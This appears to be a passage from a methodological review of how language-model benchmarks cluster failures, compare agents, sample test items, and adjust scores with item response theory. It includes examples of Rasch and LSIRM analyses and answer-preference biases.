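| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 228 | 11 | 149 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 150 | 18 | 191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 241 | 19 | 239 |

ProbeLLM's counts for DeepSeek and Llama are higher even though the numbers of clustered failures are similar. This may be partly because its local search produces many similar questions, and failures on similar questions easily form clusters. Clustering an equal number of ProbeLLM's questions that the model answered correctly would help to test this. If they formed just as many clusters, the failure clusters would mostly reflect the questions and not the model's weaknesses.

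Across 12 models, the number of clusters correlated with the error rate at 0.864. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher error rates tend to fail in more diverse ways, and that the number of clusters is a real sign of this diversity.

A simpler explanation is that models with higher error rates had more failures to cluster, since every model took 500 tests. DeepSeek failed about 209 tests and Llama about 400, or 1.9 times as many, and Llama also had 1.9 times as many clusters. Clusters averaged 11 to 14 failures for all four models in the table. If clusters stay about the same size, more failures will produce more clusters, even if the weaker model's failures are no more varied.

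However, more failures do not always mean more clusters. In the benchmark results, Claude had more clustered failures than Ministral but only a third as many clusters. In a separate ProbeLLM analysis, Ministral-3-8B had an error rate of 57% and 16 clusters, while GPT-4o mini had an error rate of 63% and ten clusters. Ministral's failures may be more varied, but the search itself can also produce a difference this large. GPT-5.2 had similar error rates in two analyses, 29% and 32%, but ProbeLLM found five clusters in the first and ten in the second, in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet generated the questions.

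Weaker models may well fail in more ways, but the correlation is poor evidence for it. A fairer comparison would give every model the same questions, draw 200 failures at random from each, and cluster those. Repeating the draws would show how much the number of clusters varies by chance.

### Counts of agent failures and a matched test

The number of failure groups cannot rank models, as ProbeAgent's results show. It sorted 72 failures by GLM-5 into 35 groups, and 11 failures by the newer GLM-5.2 into six. Both models have about one group for every two failures, so the difference in groups mostly reflects the difference in failures. That difference may come from the search rather than from a better model, since ProbeAgent built different tasks for each agent and did not search equally far. Huang and colleagues warn that the counts are "not matched comparisons".

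They therefore compared the agents separately on the same tasks. They chose tasks that some agents passed and others failed, and left out sibling tasks, which ProbeAgent builds to reproduce a particular agent's error. Only five tasks had enough valid runs to compare the agents, for a total of 18 attempts per agent.

Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate, 22.2% (4 of 18, with a 95% range of about 9% to 45%), and GPT-5.4-nano had the highest, 94.4% (17 of 18, with a 95% range of about 74% to 99%). The gap between these two agents is convincing, but the difference between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The drop from 35 groups to six therefore does not prove that the newer model fails less often.

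Kimi K3 is an even clearer example. In the original search, ProbeAgent found 87 failures by Kimi K3 and sorted them into 52 groups. Only three of the 22 model-harness combinations had more groups, but Kimi K3 did best when the agents attempted the same tasks.

The published ranges for the matched comparison are probably too narrow, because two of the five tasks supplied 12 of the 18 attempts, and repeated attempts at one task are not independent. The researchers also chose tasks that separated the agents, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary work. But these rates are much better than the group counts for deciding which agent is more reliable on these tasks.

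### Using failure patterns to choose test questions

Knowing a model's failure patterns can reduce the number of tasks a tester needs to measure its overall score precisely. Suppose one kind of task makes up 10% of real use, and a model fails half of those tasks but only 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is 6.8%. With 1,000 tasks drawn at random from real use, the standard error is 0.80 percentage points. If the tester draws 300 tasks from the weak group and 700 from the rest, then weights the results by each group's share of real use, the standard error falls to 0.56 points. Random sampling would need about 2,000 tasks to match that. The tester has to know the weak group's share of use, but not why the model fails.

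Saban tested a related use of failure patterns with FailureScope, which groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, using data from 18 models and six benchmarks. For each model, Saban built the groups from the other 17 models' results, tested the remaining model on a small sample of tasks, and ranked the groups by how badly it did on them. He then compared this ranking with one based on all the tasks, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation.

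| Number of tasks | Random sample | Sample balanced by benchmark | Sample balanced by failure group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

With 50 tasks, sampling by failure group was much better than random sampling at showing where a model was weakest. With 100 tasks, balancing the sample by benchmark worked just as well and did not require failure groups.

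These figures measure only how well a sample ranks one model's weaknesses. When Saban used 25 tasks to rank the 18 models by overall accuracy, sampling by failure group had a rank correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.72 for random sampling. It probably did worse because it guarantees small groups a minimum number of tasks, which gives them too much influence on the overall score. Weighting each group by its size should reduce the problem.

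The underlying results also look unreliable. The four leading models that Saban used to select difficult tasks, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, all failed 71% of the MMLU questions and 91% of the MBPP programming problems. These rates are implausibly high for such models, so the answer checkers probably marked many correct answers wrong. Such errors would create large, artificial differences between groups, making the groups easy to rank from a few tasks. The advantage at 50 tasks may therefore be smaller with working checkers.

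### Harder questions or a weaker model?

A model can score low on a group of questions simply because they are harder than the rest. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), models did worse on questions in Indian languages, taken from IndicMMLU-Pro, than on English questions from MMLU-Pro. The two sets may also differ in subject, difficulty and translation quality, so the study does not conclude that language alone caused the gap. Testing more questions from the same two benchmarks would measure the gap more precisely but would not explain it.

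Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, uses

log-odds of a right answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a right answer and the probability of a wrong one. A probability of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. If a question is harder by 1.2 units, the log-odds fall to 0.19, which corresponds to a probability of 55%. A model that scores 80% on ordinary questions and 55% on these harder ones therefore has no special weakness there. If it scored 40% on them, it would be 15 points below the score expected from its ability.

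*The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this approach to compare a model's results across languages. It uses the same questions in several languages and assumes that translation does not change their difficulty. If the translations are good enough for this to hold, difficulty cancels out and unequal question sets are no longer a problem.

In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) adjusted for difficulty on a benchmark of 820 problems. They used results from 53 test configurations, mostly models at particular thinking settings, to estimate how hard each problem is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They also corrected for how leniently each model judge graded. They then held these estimates fixed and calculated each model's ability in each category.

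Most category abilities were within a few tenths of a unit of the model's overall ability. In the Rasch model, a 0.3-unit drop in ability lowers an expected score from 70% to 63%, so these differences are modest. A few models still stood out, such as Claude 4.6 Opus on reasoning about time and GPT 5.4 Pro on puzzles. Patel and colleagues attribute the similar abilities across categories to their benchmark, where a typical problem requires several skills. A benchmark with more distinct skills could show larger differences.

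Adjusting for difficulty can also hide weaknesses that all models share. If every model is bad at reading clocks, the method will estimate that clock questions are difficult, and no model will appear weak on them. This matters little to someone choosing between the models, since none has an advantage. A developer deciding what to fix would still want to know about the weakness, so the unadjusted score remains useful.

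### Patterns that follow the answer key

Even after adjustment for difficulty, a model's pattern of errors may have little to do with the skill that a group of questions is supposed to test. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BBH. They extended the Rasch model by giving every model and question a position on a map:

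log-odds of a right answer = model's ability + question's easiness − distance between model and question

The method places a model closer on the map to questions on which the model does better than its ability and the questions' easiness would predict. The map can therefore separate models with the same overall score. On several tasks, including Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, the map also separated questions by their correct answers.

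| Model | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 49% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 51% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 92% |

BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma have almost the same score on the task but make opposite errors. BgGPT got the credit it would get by always answering "Yes", and Hebrew-Gemma got the credit it would get by always answering "No". A method that sorts questions by skill would classify both as weak at working out who is lying. But these results do not show whether either model can do that, and a developer should first find out why each model favours one answer.

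Such preferences can also affect which model looks better. Luo and colleagues compared a version of Phi-3-mini with a DeepSeek model that had 14 fewer correct answers. Only one of the two models was right on 2,158 of the 5,761 questions. When the researchers removed the estimated effect of each model's answer preferences from its score, Phi fell from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

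The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate test of 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on option labels, such as A or B, with a ranking based on the text of the options. Adjusting for label preferences reduced the rank correlation from 0.98 to 0.88. The right choice depends on how people will use the model. If an application asks for a letter and acts on it, a preference for "A" will cause real errors, and a score meant to predict the application's reliability should include them.
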